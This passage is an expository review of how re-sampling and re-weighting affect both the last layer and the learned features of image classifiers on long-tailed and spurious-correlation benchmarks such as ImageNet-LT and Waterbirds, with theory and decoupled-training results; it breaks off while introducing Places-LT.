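# Re-sampling hard examples: why it can correct a classifier yet weaken the features beneath it

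## Background: features, the last layer, rare classes and spurious features

Re-balancing is a way of training a classifier on data in which some kinds of example are scarce. Ordinary training uses every example equally often, while re-balancing uses the scarce examples more often or gives mistakes on them more weight. The resulting classifier usually does better on rare classes and unusual cases. Since 2019, however, several experiments have suggested that re-balancing can also weaken a neural network's internal features, the numbers it computes about an image before classifying it. Researchers broadly agree that re-balancing improves the classifier's decisions, but they disagree about whether it damages the features, and the experimental results are mixed.

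### Backbone and last layer

An image classification network takes an image's pixels x and returns one of C classes. Nearly all such networks have two parts. The backbone, which is every layer but the last, turns the pixels into a vector z = f(x; θ), where θ stands for the backbone's adjustable parameters. This vector is called the image's features, or its representation, and has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. The last layer, also called the classifier, is linear. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, write its output as Wᵀz + b, so each class j has its own weight vector w_j and constant b_j, and its score is w_j·z + b_j. The network returns the class with the highest score.

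Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the backbone and the last layer together to lower the average loss over the training data as it stands. The loss on an example is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The backbone learns to compute numbers that represent features of an image, such as shapes, textures and parts of objects, and the last layer learns how much each number should count for or against each class.

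A classifier can therefore go wrong in two places. The features may lack the information needed to separate two classes, in which case no choice of last-layer weights can recover it. Or the features may separate the classes, but the last layer puts the boundary between them in the wrong place. After ordinary training on uneven data, Kang and colleagues found that classes with more images had longer weight vectors, a sign of misplaced boundaries. Longer vectors produce larger scores, so the classifier assigns a larger region of the feature space to common classes, and images of rare classes fall into it. Correcting this requires changing only W and b.

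### Rare classes: ImageNet-LT

In a long-tailed dataset a few head classes have most of the examples and many tail classes have very few. Collections of real photographs are often long-tailed. iNaturalist 2018, a set of wildlife pictures, has between 2 and 1,000 images for each of its 8,142 species.

The usual laboratory version is ImageNet-LT, which Liu, Miao and colleagues introduced in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019). They made it by sampling unevenly from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It has 1,000 classes and 115,846 training images, with 1,280 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. Its imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, is 256.

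Researchers report accuracy separately for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (fewer than 20). *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) counts 391, 473 and 136 classes in these bands in one dataset. *LIFT+* (2025) uses the same dataset and cut-offs, so results from different years are fairly easy to compare.

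The test set is balanced, with 50 images per class, and few-shot classes make up 13.6 percent of it. Together they have at most 2,584 training images, about 2 percent of the total, so ignoring them would barely lower a model's accuracy on a test set with the same proportions as the training set. Kang and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, in the ordinary way and measured 65.9 percent accuracy on many-shot classes, 37.5 on medium-shot and 7.7 on few-shot, for 44.4 percent overall.

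Two problems explain the 7.7, according to Zhang, Kang and colleagues' 2021 survey, *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*. Uneven class sizes bias the model towards head classes, and the tail classes have too few images to learn from. Re-balancing addresses the bias but can do little about the shortage, because repeating images adds no new ones.

### Spurious features: Waterbirds

A core feature is a property that defines the label, such as the shape of a bird. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't define it, such as the water in the background of most waterbird pictures. The standard test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such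 as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". In the training set, they placed 95 percent of each type on a matching background (ocean or lake for waterbirds, forest for landbirds) and 5 percent on the other type's background.

Label and background together define four groups. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, list their sizes among the 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The 240 images with mismatched backgrounds are bias-conflicting examples, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. A classifier that used only the background would be 95 percent accurate on the training images, and its errors would be the 240 bias-conflicting ones.

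Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so the field reports worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, which gives the rare groups enough images for a reliable measurement. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 reached 97.3 percent accuracy on average and 60.0 percent on its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so a 40-point drop on a group with 1.2 percent of the images lowers the average by less than half a point. The same network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it had not learned a rule that worked on new pictures of waterbirds on land.

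(Some of the original labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version, and small differences between methods on the original set deserve some caution.)

Either the features or the last layer can cause a low worst-group score. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) removed the backgrounds from test images of birds and found that ordinarily trained networks reached close to 94 percent worst-group accuracy, so their features evidently contained information about the birds. But *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) points out that a single entry of the feature vector can mix core and spurious information, in which case the last layer cannot keep one and drop the other.

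### Why tail classes and minority groups pose a similar problem

Average loss is a sum over examples, so whatever is rare contributes little to it, while the tests above count every class or every group separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put both cases into one formula. They treat an image x as core features x_core plus an attribute a, such as the background, and apply Bayes' theorem:

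P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The first factor contains the evidence that should decide the label. A spurious correlation inflates the middle factor for labels that usually occur with the attribute. Class imbalance inflates the last factor for common classes.

Waterbirds has both distortions. Among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1. Class imbalance accounts for a factor of 3.3, since the training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, and the link between background and bird type accounts for a factor of 19. A model that learns these odds starts with a strong bias against classifying any bird on land as a waterbird. The balanced test set removes the factor of 19 because its backgrounds are not linked to bird type.

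In practice, the two problems differ in which labels are available. Anyone training a classifier has the class labels and can count the examples in each class, but group labels are often missing. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give the example of a classifier for toxic comments, where someone would have to label every comment with every demographic identity it mentions. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) adds that in many real problems nobody knows beforehand what the spurious feature is. Even methods that train without group labels tend to need some to choose settings. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared seven methods on four datasets. Worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, when the validation data (the held-out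 examples used for tuning) had no group labels.

When group labels are missing, the way a network's loss changes during training can be used in their place. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, 99 percent of which appeared in a colour that matched their label. Accuracy on an unbiased test set was 50 percent, against 96 percent after training on unbiased data. When they trained networks to predict the colour instead, its correlation with the digit did no harm. The spurious feature was harmful only when it was easier to learn than the intended one. In those cases, the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and fell late in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that the spurious feature is learned faster than the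 core one in the early stages.

A hard example is one that a model trained in the usual way gets wrong or learns late, often because its spurious feature points to the wrong label. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, for instance, train a first model briefly, treat the examples it gets wrong as hard, and repeat them when training a second model.

### Sampling rules and loss weights

Training proceeds in small batches of examples, and a sampling rule fixes the chance that the next example comes from a given class. Kang and colleagues cover the common rules with one formula. If class j has n_j training examples, the probability of drawing from it is

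p_j = n_j^q / Σ_i n_i^q

With q = 1, every image is equally likely to be drawn. This is ordinary sampling, also called uniform or instance-balanced sampling, and on ImageNet-LT it draws from the largest class 256 times as often as from the smallest. With q = 1/2, called square-root sampling, the ratio drops to 16. With q = 0, called class-balanced sampling, every class has the same probability, 1/C.

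Progressively balanced sampling moves from one end to the other during training. At epoch t out of T (an epoch is one training set's worth of draws) the probability is

p_j(t) = (1 − t/T) × p_j(instance-balanced) + (t/T) × p_j(class-balanced)

so the network begins with the natural mix and finishes with equal classes.

With class-balanced sampling, an epoch of 115,846 draws on ImageNet-LT includes each class about 116 times. Each image in the five-image class then appears about 23 times per epoch, and each image in the largest class about once every 11 epochs. Over the 90 epochs that Kang and colleagues used, that makes roughly 2,085 appearances for an image in the five-image class and 8 for one in the largest class, compared with 90 for both under uniform sampling. Intuitively, we might expect this to produce worse features, because the backbone trains repeatedly on a handful of tail images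 and on much less of the variety in the head classes.

The same formula works for groups in place of classes, provided the group labels exist. On Waterbirds the choice decides how often the network meets a bias-conflicting example:

| Group | Training images | Uniform | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 47.5% | 25% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 25% |
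| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 47.5% | 25% |

Class balancing makes the two kinds of bird equally common, but the background still matches the bird 95 percent of the time. Only group balancing removes this correlation. Subsampling is a cruder way to balance the groups. It discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds.

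Re-weighting multiplies the loss of chosen examples by a weight, without changing the sampling. In the usual form, given by Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, an example's weight is inversely proportional to the frequency of its class. To match class-balanced sampling on ImageNet-LT, an image from the smallest class would get a weight of about 23 and one from the largest about 0.09.

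Re-weighting and re-sampling push the network's parameters in the same direction on average, but An, Ying and Zhu (2020) show in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that they differ in how noisy the individual steps are. With batches of 512, an image from the five-image class turns up about once in 45 batches under re-weighting and counts 23 times, while under class-balanced sampling one turns up in about every second batch and counts once. An and colleagues worked through a toy problem with two minima, in which the group that should determine which minimum is correct made up 60 percent of the population but 10 percent of the data. At their learning rate, each step multiplied the expected squared distance from the correct minimum by 1.3 under re-weighting and by 0.55 under re-sampling. Re-weighting also loses its effect in long training.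 Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain that it helps rare classes early on, but a network large enough to fit every training example reaches much the same solution with or without the weights.

### The two claims under test

The first claim is that, with the features held fixed, a last layer fitted on balanced data places its boundaries better than one fitted on the original data. The second is that re-balancing harms the features, so that even a well-fitted last layer performs worse on features from a backbone trained on re-balanced data than on features from ordinary training.

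Joint training uses the same sampling rule for the backbone and the last layer, so its accuracy can't show how the rule affects each part. If class-balanced sampling raises accuracy, the last layer may have improved more than the features worsened, or the features may not have worsened at all. Kang and colleagues separated the two effects with decoupled training, which trains the backbone first, freezes it, and then trains a new last layer.

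## Theory: what re-balancing does to the last layer and to the features

### Correcting the boundary without new features

Bayes' rule shows how good features can end in biased decisions, and why the last layer alone can remove the bias. For an image x taken as a whole, without separating core features from background, the rule is

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

Here P(x | y) measures how typical the image is of class y, and P(y) is the share of class y in the training data. Ordinary training pushes a network's scores towards log P(y | x), so each score splits into parts:

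score of y = log P(x | y) + log P(y) + a term that is the same for every class

Class frequency therefore adds a constant to each class's score, regardless of the image. A class with 100 times as many training images as another gets a score advantage of ln 100, or about 4.6. At ImageNet-LT's imbalance ratio of 256, the advantage is about 5.5.

On a balanced test set every class is equally common, so the best guess is the class with the largest P(x | y). Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, find this class by subtracting log P(y) from each class's score (logit). Suppose a network gives a common class a score of 5.0 and a class 100 times rarer a score of 2.0. The common class leads by 3.0, or odds of 20 to 1. After the subtraction the rare class leads by 1.6, or 5 to 1. The last layer computes each score as w_y·z + b_y, and the subtraction changes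 only the constant b_y, by an amount that depends only on the class counts.

Menon and colleagues proved that this rule minimizes the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the separate classes, provided that the scores match the true log-probabilities. They then tried it on real images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and the "LT" versions have an imbalance ratio of 100. The balanced errors, in percent, were:

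| Dataset | Ordinary training | Subtraction after training | Correction inside the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.2 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.6 | 58.2 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 38.7 | 34.0 | 33.6 |

The subtraction leaves the features from ordinary training unchanged, so the gains of 3.4 to 4.7 points come only from changing the boundary. This is direct evidence that a better last layer helps.

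The version in the last column adds log P(y) to the scores inside the training loss, so the correction also affects how the backbone learns its features. It did slightly better than the subtraction on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 2.1 points, so any harm to the features was too small to cancel the benefits of training this way. But the adjusted loss still uses every image equally often, so we can't infer much from this result about the harm that repeating images might do.

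The proof depends on two assumptions that real networks often break. One is calibration, meaning that the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) states this as a condition. If a network's scores are twice as large as they should be, the head start grows from 4.6 to 9.2 units, and subtracting 4.6 removes only half of it. Menon and colleagues therefore multiply log P(y) by an adjustable factor. The best value of the factor lowered the error on CIFAR-10-LT from 22.6 to 19.1 percent, but by less than half a point on the other datasets. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) also cautions that a correction after training can be only as good as the scores it starts from.

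The other assumption is that a class's training images are representative of its test images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this is doubtful for tail classes, because their few training images cannot show how varied each class is.

Correcting for class frequency twice is also a mistake. Class-balanced sampling already removes log P(y) from the scores, so applying logit adjustment as well gives the rarest class an advantage of 4.6 units. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares logit adjustment under uniform and class-balanced sampling on CIFAR-100-LT, with the same image augmentation. Uniform sampling reached 47.2 percent overall accuracy. Class-balanced sampling raised few-shot accuracy from 26.1 to 31.4 percent, but lowered many-shot accuracy from 62.4 to 48.7 percent and overall accuracy to 45.0 percent.

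A spurious feature is harder to correct than class imbalance, because the head start depends on the image. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds 62 to 1 on land, which gives "landbird" a head start of 4.1 units. On water, waterbirds outnumber landbirds 5.7 to 1, which gives "waterbird" a head start of 1.7 units, so no single constant cancels both. In the formula from Yang and colleagues, 1.2 units come from the class sizes, and a constant can remove those. The other 2.9 come from the link between bird and background, and their sign flips with the background. To cancel them, the last layer has to extract the background from the features and subtract its influence, which it cannot do if the features mix bird and background too closely.

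### What repetition does to the training data

Re-sampling can make the same correction to the boundary, but it also changes the mix of images that trains the backbone. If an epoch has N draws spread evenly over K classes, an image in a class of n_k images is drawn N / (K × n_k) times on average. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yuan, 2026) used a version of CIFAR-100-LT with 10,847 images, 500 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. The table gives these averages for that dataset under class-balanced sampling and for Waterbirds under group-balanced sampling. Uniform sampling would give 1 in every row.

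| Class or group | Images | Draws per image per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, largest class | 500 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, smallest class | 5 | 21.7 |
| Waterbirds, landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds, waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.1 |
| Waterbirds, landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds, waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 |

Over Yuan's 200 training epochs, class-balanced sampling shows the network each image of the smallest class about 4,300 times and each image of the largest class about 43 times. The network still sees nearly all of the images in the common classes, but much less often.

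A standard summary of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average as precise as the weighted one, if the examples are independent and equally variable. With equal weights, it is the number of examples. Under balanced sampling, each image in a class or group of n_k images has a weight proportional to 1/n_k, so with K classes or groups the effective sample size is K² / Σ(1/n_k). For Waterbirds this is 16 / 0.0245, or about 650 of the 4,795 images. For CIFAR-100-LT it is 10,000 / 4.56, or about 2,190 of the 10,847.

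Small classes cause most of the drop. In CIFAR-100-LT, 31 classes have 20 images or fewer. Together they contain about 325 images, or 3 percent of the data, but receive 31 percent of the draws.

Subsampling costs more by this measure. The 224 Waterbirds images it leaves are about a third of what group-balanced sampling keeps.

The effective sample size applies to averages, so it cannot predict a network's accuracy, but it suggests why repetition might affect the features more than the class boundaries. All images within a class have the same weight, so an estimate that concerns one class, such as its average feature vector, loses no precision. Estimates the network makes from all classes together do lose precision. These plausibly include detectors for edges, textures and parts of objects, because images of many classes help to train them.

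### Gradient noise for a tail class

Repetition also changes how noisy the training steps are. Let b be the batch size and p the chance that a draw comes from a given class. Suppose the gradients of that class's images have mean m and variance σ². If the draws are independent, the class's contribution to the batch gradient has mean p × m and variance

[p σ² + p(1 − p) m²] / b

For a rare class, both terms are nearly proportional to p. For the smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT, class-balanced sampling raises p from 5/10,847 to 1/100, so the variance rises by a factor of about 22.

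Yuan's Proposition 1 gives a factor of about 470 for the same class, because it takes the variance to be proportional to p² σ² / (b × n_k). The class has the same five images under both sampling rules, so n_k cancels from the ratio and leaves the squared increase in p, 21.7², which is about 470. Under independent draws, which Yuan also assumes, the batch contains 21.7 times as many images of the class. Averaging over them divides the variance by 21.7, which brings the factor back to 22. The factor of 470 would hold if the number of images behind the class's average gradient stayed the same.

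The larger figure is correct for re-weighting. If the sampler draws images uniformly and the loss weights each image of the smallest class by 21.7, the class's variance rises by a factor of 21.7², or about 470. The difference between 22 and 470 is the extra noise that An and colleagues found in re-weighting.

Yuan's expression, summed over all classes, equals σ² / (b × n_eff). Apart from the factor b, this is the variance due to which training images happened to be collected. This variance is about five times as large under class-balanced sampling as under uniform sampling, because n_eff is 2,190 rather than 10,847.

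Neither factor makes the tail class's gradient noisier relative to its size. Class-balanced sampling multiplies the class's average contribution by 21.7 but its standard deviation by only the square root of 21.7, or 4.7, so the relative noise falls. With batches of 128, the smallest class goes from 0.06 images per batch to 1.3. Yuan proposes that the factor of 470 made tail accuracy unstable under class-balanced sampling. The corrected factor weakens that explanation. Yuan also found that tail accuracy was slightly lower than under uniform sampling, and proposes that the network memorizes five images it sees thousands of times, an explanation that does not depend on gradient noise.

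### Why re-weighting fades in networks that fit all their data

Classical statistics recommends weighting examples when the training mix differs from the test mix, and with unlimited data the weighted loss has the right minimum. This reasoning depends on the model having to make some errors, because the weights then affect which examples it gets wrong. A large neural network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't face this trade-off.

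In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs the effect had almost disappeared. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82 percent of test images on average, about the same as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78 percent).

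The mechanism is a matter of scale. Let m be the margin of an example, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Once m is large, the standard loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 100 is therefore equivalent to a fixed 4.6 units of margin. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores larger, so the margins keep growing and the 4.6 units matter less and less. For linear classifiers, the boundary converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a short argument for why weights cannot move it in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* A whole-number weight is the same as repeating an example that many times, and copies of a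 point do not change which points are nearest. The argument therefore also covers re-sampling by repetition. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Anything that stops the scores from growing should preserve the effect of re-weighting. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, did so in part. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not. Stopping early also works. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT, which normally takes 3 or 4 epochs, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. In a small replication, Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, also found that the effect faded and that L2 partly preserved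 it. Most networks train with some regularization for a limited time, so re-weighting has some effect in practice. Its strength depends on settings chosen for other reasons, which was Byrd and Lipton's main complaint.

Under re-weighting, making a model larger can raise its worst-group error. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, re-weighted the groups in Waterbirds and varied the size of the model. They kept a pretrained backbone fixed, expanded its features into between 1 and 10,000 random combinations, and fitted a linear classifier to them. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6 percent, came with 90 combinations, too few to fit all the training images. Among models large enough to fit them all, the lowest was 42.4 percent. Because the backbone never changed, poorer features cannot explain the gap. When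 the researchers also trained whole networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is correlated with being female, the worst-group error rose from 25.6 percent for the narrowest network to over 60 percent for wide ones.

They argue that training favours the solution that memorizes the fewest examples. A classifier that relies on the background has to memorize only the few images with mismatched backgrounds, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize every image in which the bird is hard to make out, which can be many more. Their theorem makes this precise for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. Under its conditions, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, worse than guessing, while a small re-weighted model can stay below one quarter. These conditions are extreme, with at least 99.95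 percent of examples in the majority groups against 95 percent in Waterbirds, but the experiments show that the failure also happens under milder ones.

By this explanation, discarding majority images should work where re-weighting fails, because it leaves fewer images for a classifier based on core features to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4 percent of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the best re-weighted network trained on all the data.

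Wang and colleagues trace the fading of the weights' effect to the shape of the loss. With a loss that falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m, a weight no longer amounts to a fixed shift, and the final boundary depends on the weights however long training lasts. For two classes whose sizes differ by a factor of r, they proved that weighting the rare class by about r³, rather than the usual r, drives the test error towards zero as the data grow, in a setting where the maximum-margin classifier's test error is at least one eighth. Their networks, trained past the point of fitting all the data, did better with this loss than with the standard one on a cat-and-dog set with a 10:1 imbalance and on a small part of CelebA. Early stopping improved the results with both losses. They add that corrections to the scores inside the loss, such as the one in the last column of the table of balanced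 errors, also lose their effect for the same reason if training has neither regularization nor early stopping.

Refitting only the last layer is often a milder case, because a linear layer may not be able to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed two classes with bell-shaped feature distributions, d features and n training images. Let π be the share of the rare class and δ = d/n. The usual weight for the rare class is the ratio of class sizes, (1 − π)/π. The weight that minimizes the error on the worse class is larger:

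(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ / (2π − δ)

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight can equalize the errors of the two classes. In experiments that refitted the last layer of real networks on CelebA and CIFAR-10, smaller refitting sets needed larger weights, as the formula predicts.

For a given distance between the classes, the predicted error depends only on d / n_eff, the number of features divided by the effective sample size. In the example above, with the class centres four standard deviations apart, weighting gives a ratio of 0.31 and an error of 5.5 percent on both classes. Discarding common images until the classes are equal gives a ratio of 0.5 and an error of 9.1 percent. Sagawa and colleagues found the reverse, and the difference comes from whether the model can fit all its training data. Weighting works when the model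 cannot, and it keeps every image in use. When the model can fit everything, weighting has no effect in the long run, while discarding images at least changes the solution.

### Feature learning under re-weighting

All of these results on test error treat the inputs to the last layer as fixed. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also model the features, by letting training adjust each training image's feature vector directly, together with the last layer. In this model, how long it takes to learn a distinction between classes depends on how many images show it. If common classes have R times as many images as rare ones, ordinary training takes about √R times as long to separate two rare classes as two common ones, or ten times as long at R = 100. Weighting classes by the inverse square root of their frequency makes these times equal.

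A small network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10, behaved in much the same way. Ordinary training separated the two common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. With re-weighting, the network had made balanced progress on all of them by step 70.

In this model, training ends at the same scores with or without weights, which suggests that re-balancing helps the features early and does them no lasting harm. But the model has no images or backbone, only a free vector for each training example, so it cannot show whether what a network learns from one picture carries over to another. Any damage from repetition would appear there, when a backbone that has seen five pictures thousands of times is given a sixth. Re-balancing improves the features by speeding up the learning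 of rare classes, but weakens them by reducing the variety seen from common ones. None of these theorems determines which effect is larger.

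## Experiments that freeze the features and swap the classifier

Researchers can't tell from theory whether re-balancing helps the features more than it harms them, so they have measured it. In decoupled training, they train the backbone with one sampling rule, then freeze it and train a new last layer with the same rule or a different one. Repeating this for every pair of rules gives a grid of test accuracies.

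A(f, c) is the accuracy of a network whose features were trained with sampling rule f and whose last layer was trained with rule c. If A(uniform, balanced) is higher than A(uniform, uniform), balanced sampling produced a better last layer, because both networks have the same features. If A(uniform, balanced) is also higher than A(balanced, balanced), uniform sampling produced better features, because both last layers were trained with the same rule. Joint training only gives results for f = c, so it can't separate the two effects.

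Two groups published versions of this experiment in 2019.

### Uniform features with a balanced last layer

Kang and colleagues began with joint training. They trained a ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet-LT for 90 epochs under each of four sampling rules and measured these accuracies, in percent:

| Joint training | Uniform | Class-balanced | Square-root | Progressively balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 65.9 | 61.8 | 64.3 | 61.9 |
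| Medium-shot | 37.5 | 40.1 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 19.4 |
| All | 44.4 | 45.1 | 46.8 | 47.2 |

All three alternatives to uniform sampling raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on the many-shot classes. Progressively balanced sampling gained the most overall, and class-balanced sampling gained the least, at 0.7 points.

They then took the network trained with uniform sampling, froze its backbone, reset the last layer to random values and trained that layer for 10 epochs with class-balanced sampling. This method, called classifier re-training (cRT), reached 49.5 percent overall, 5.1 points above the same network with its original last layer and 2.3 above the best joint training. Because the features did not change, the 5.1 points directly measure how much a balanced last layer helps.

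Testing the second claim, that re-sampling can weaken the features, requires comparing backbones. The network trained with class-balanced sampling throughout and the one refitted with cRT have nearly the same many-shot accuracy, 61.8 and 61.5 percent. But cRT did better on medium-shot classes, with 46.2 percent against 40.1, and on few-shot classes, with 27.0 against 15.5. Both last layers were trained on balanced draws, so much of the gap probably comes from the backbone.

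Kang and colleagues also ran a fairer test by refitting the last layer on backbones trained with each of the four sampling rules. Features from uniform sampling gave the best overall, medium-shot and few-shot accuracy, but not the best many-shot accuracy. This is a little surprising, because if class-balanced sampling harmed features mainly by reducing the variety of head-class images, the many-shot classes should have suffered most. A loss on the rarer classes fits better with memorization, in which the backbone learns the few repeated tail images individually and handles new images of the same classes badly.

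A further experiment allowed more of the network to change in the second stage. All four versions start from the uniformly trained network and continue with class-balanced sampling:

| Part retrained in the second stage | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Whole network, a tenth of the learning rate | 61.9 | 45.6 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
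| Last block of the backbone and last layer | 61.4 | 45.8 | 24.5 | 48.9 |
| Last layer only | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

The 46.3 percent is partly an effect of the learning rate. Restarting at the full learning rate lowered accuracy on many-shot classes by 6 points, and a smaller rate recovered that loss. At the smaller rate, a gap of 0.7 points overall and 4.2 on few-shot classes remains. Retraining the backbone on balanced data therefore did the most harm to the few-shot classes, which the balancing was supposed to help.

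### Weight norms and four ways to correct them

Larger classes end up with longer weight vectors after ordinary training, plausibly because each training image pushes its own class's vector towards its features, and a class with 1,280 images collects far more of these pushes than a class with 5. Leaving out the constant b_j, the score of class j is

w_j·z = ‖w_j‖ × ‖z‖ × cos(angle between w_j and z)

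If one class's vector is twice as long as another's, the shorter one needs more than twice the cosine to give a higher score. After cRT, the vectors were nearly equal in length, with those of few-shot classes slightly longer.

Kang and colleagues tried three other corrections on the same frozen features. The nearest class mean classifier (NCM) averages the feature vectors of each class's training images and assigns a test image to the class whose average is closest, for example by cosine similarity. It has no weights, and a class's size has no direct effect on its score.

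τ-normalization keeps the original last layer and shrinks its longer vectors:

w̃_j = w_j / ‖w_j‖^τ

Setting τ = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and setting τ = 1 gives every vector length 1. For values in between, a vector of length L ends up with length L^(1−τ). At τ = 0.7, the value chosen for ImageNet-LT, a vector that was twice as long as another becomes 1.23 times as long. The method requires choosing τ but no further training. As τ increases, many-shot accuracy falls and few-shot accuracy rises.

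Learnable weight scaling (LWS) multiplies each class's weight vector by its own factor, w̃_j = f_j × w_j. It learns these factors with class-balanced sampling and keeps everything else frozen.

On the ResNeXt-50 features from uniform sampling, the accuracies were:

| Last layer | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| NCM | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
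| cRT | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
| τ-normalization | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| LWS | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |

(The cRT row comes from a separate set of results and differs from the earlier 49.5 by a tenth of a point.)

LWS learns 1,000 numbers on ImageNet-LT and cRT learns about two million, yet LWS did slightly better. Ordinary training evidently gave the weight vectors good enough directions, even for classes with only a few images, and most of the correctable error came from their lengths.

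The gains were similar for networks of other sizes. cRT raised a small ResNet-10 from 34.8 to 41.8 percent and a large ResNeXt-152 from 47.8 to 52.4. Kang and colleagues also reran the more elaborate method that Liu, Miao and colleagues published along with ImageNet-LT, which adds a memory of class prototypes to the network. On ResNeXt-50, it scored 37.7 percent with its original training recipe and 46.3 with Kang and colleagues' first stage, which was still below cRT.

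### Wildlife and scenes

iNaturalist 2018 is a harder test of whether the result depends on an artificial dataset, because its imbalance arose naturally. A ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs reached 65.8 percent with its original last layer, 68.2 with cRT, 69.3 with τ-normalization and 69.5 with LWS. The gains are smaller than on ImageNet-LT, partly because the original few-shot accuracy was already 61.7 percent. NCM did worse than the original last layer, at 63.1 percent. After τ-normalization the three bands were almost level, at 71.1, 68.9 and 69.3 percent.

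Places-LT contains 62,500 photographs of 365 kinds of scene, with between 5 and 4,980 per class. The imbalance ratio is 996. Kang and colleagues started here from a ResNet-152 already trained on the full, balanced ImageNet, and fine-tuned it with uniform sampling before refitting the last layer:
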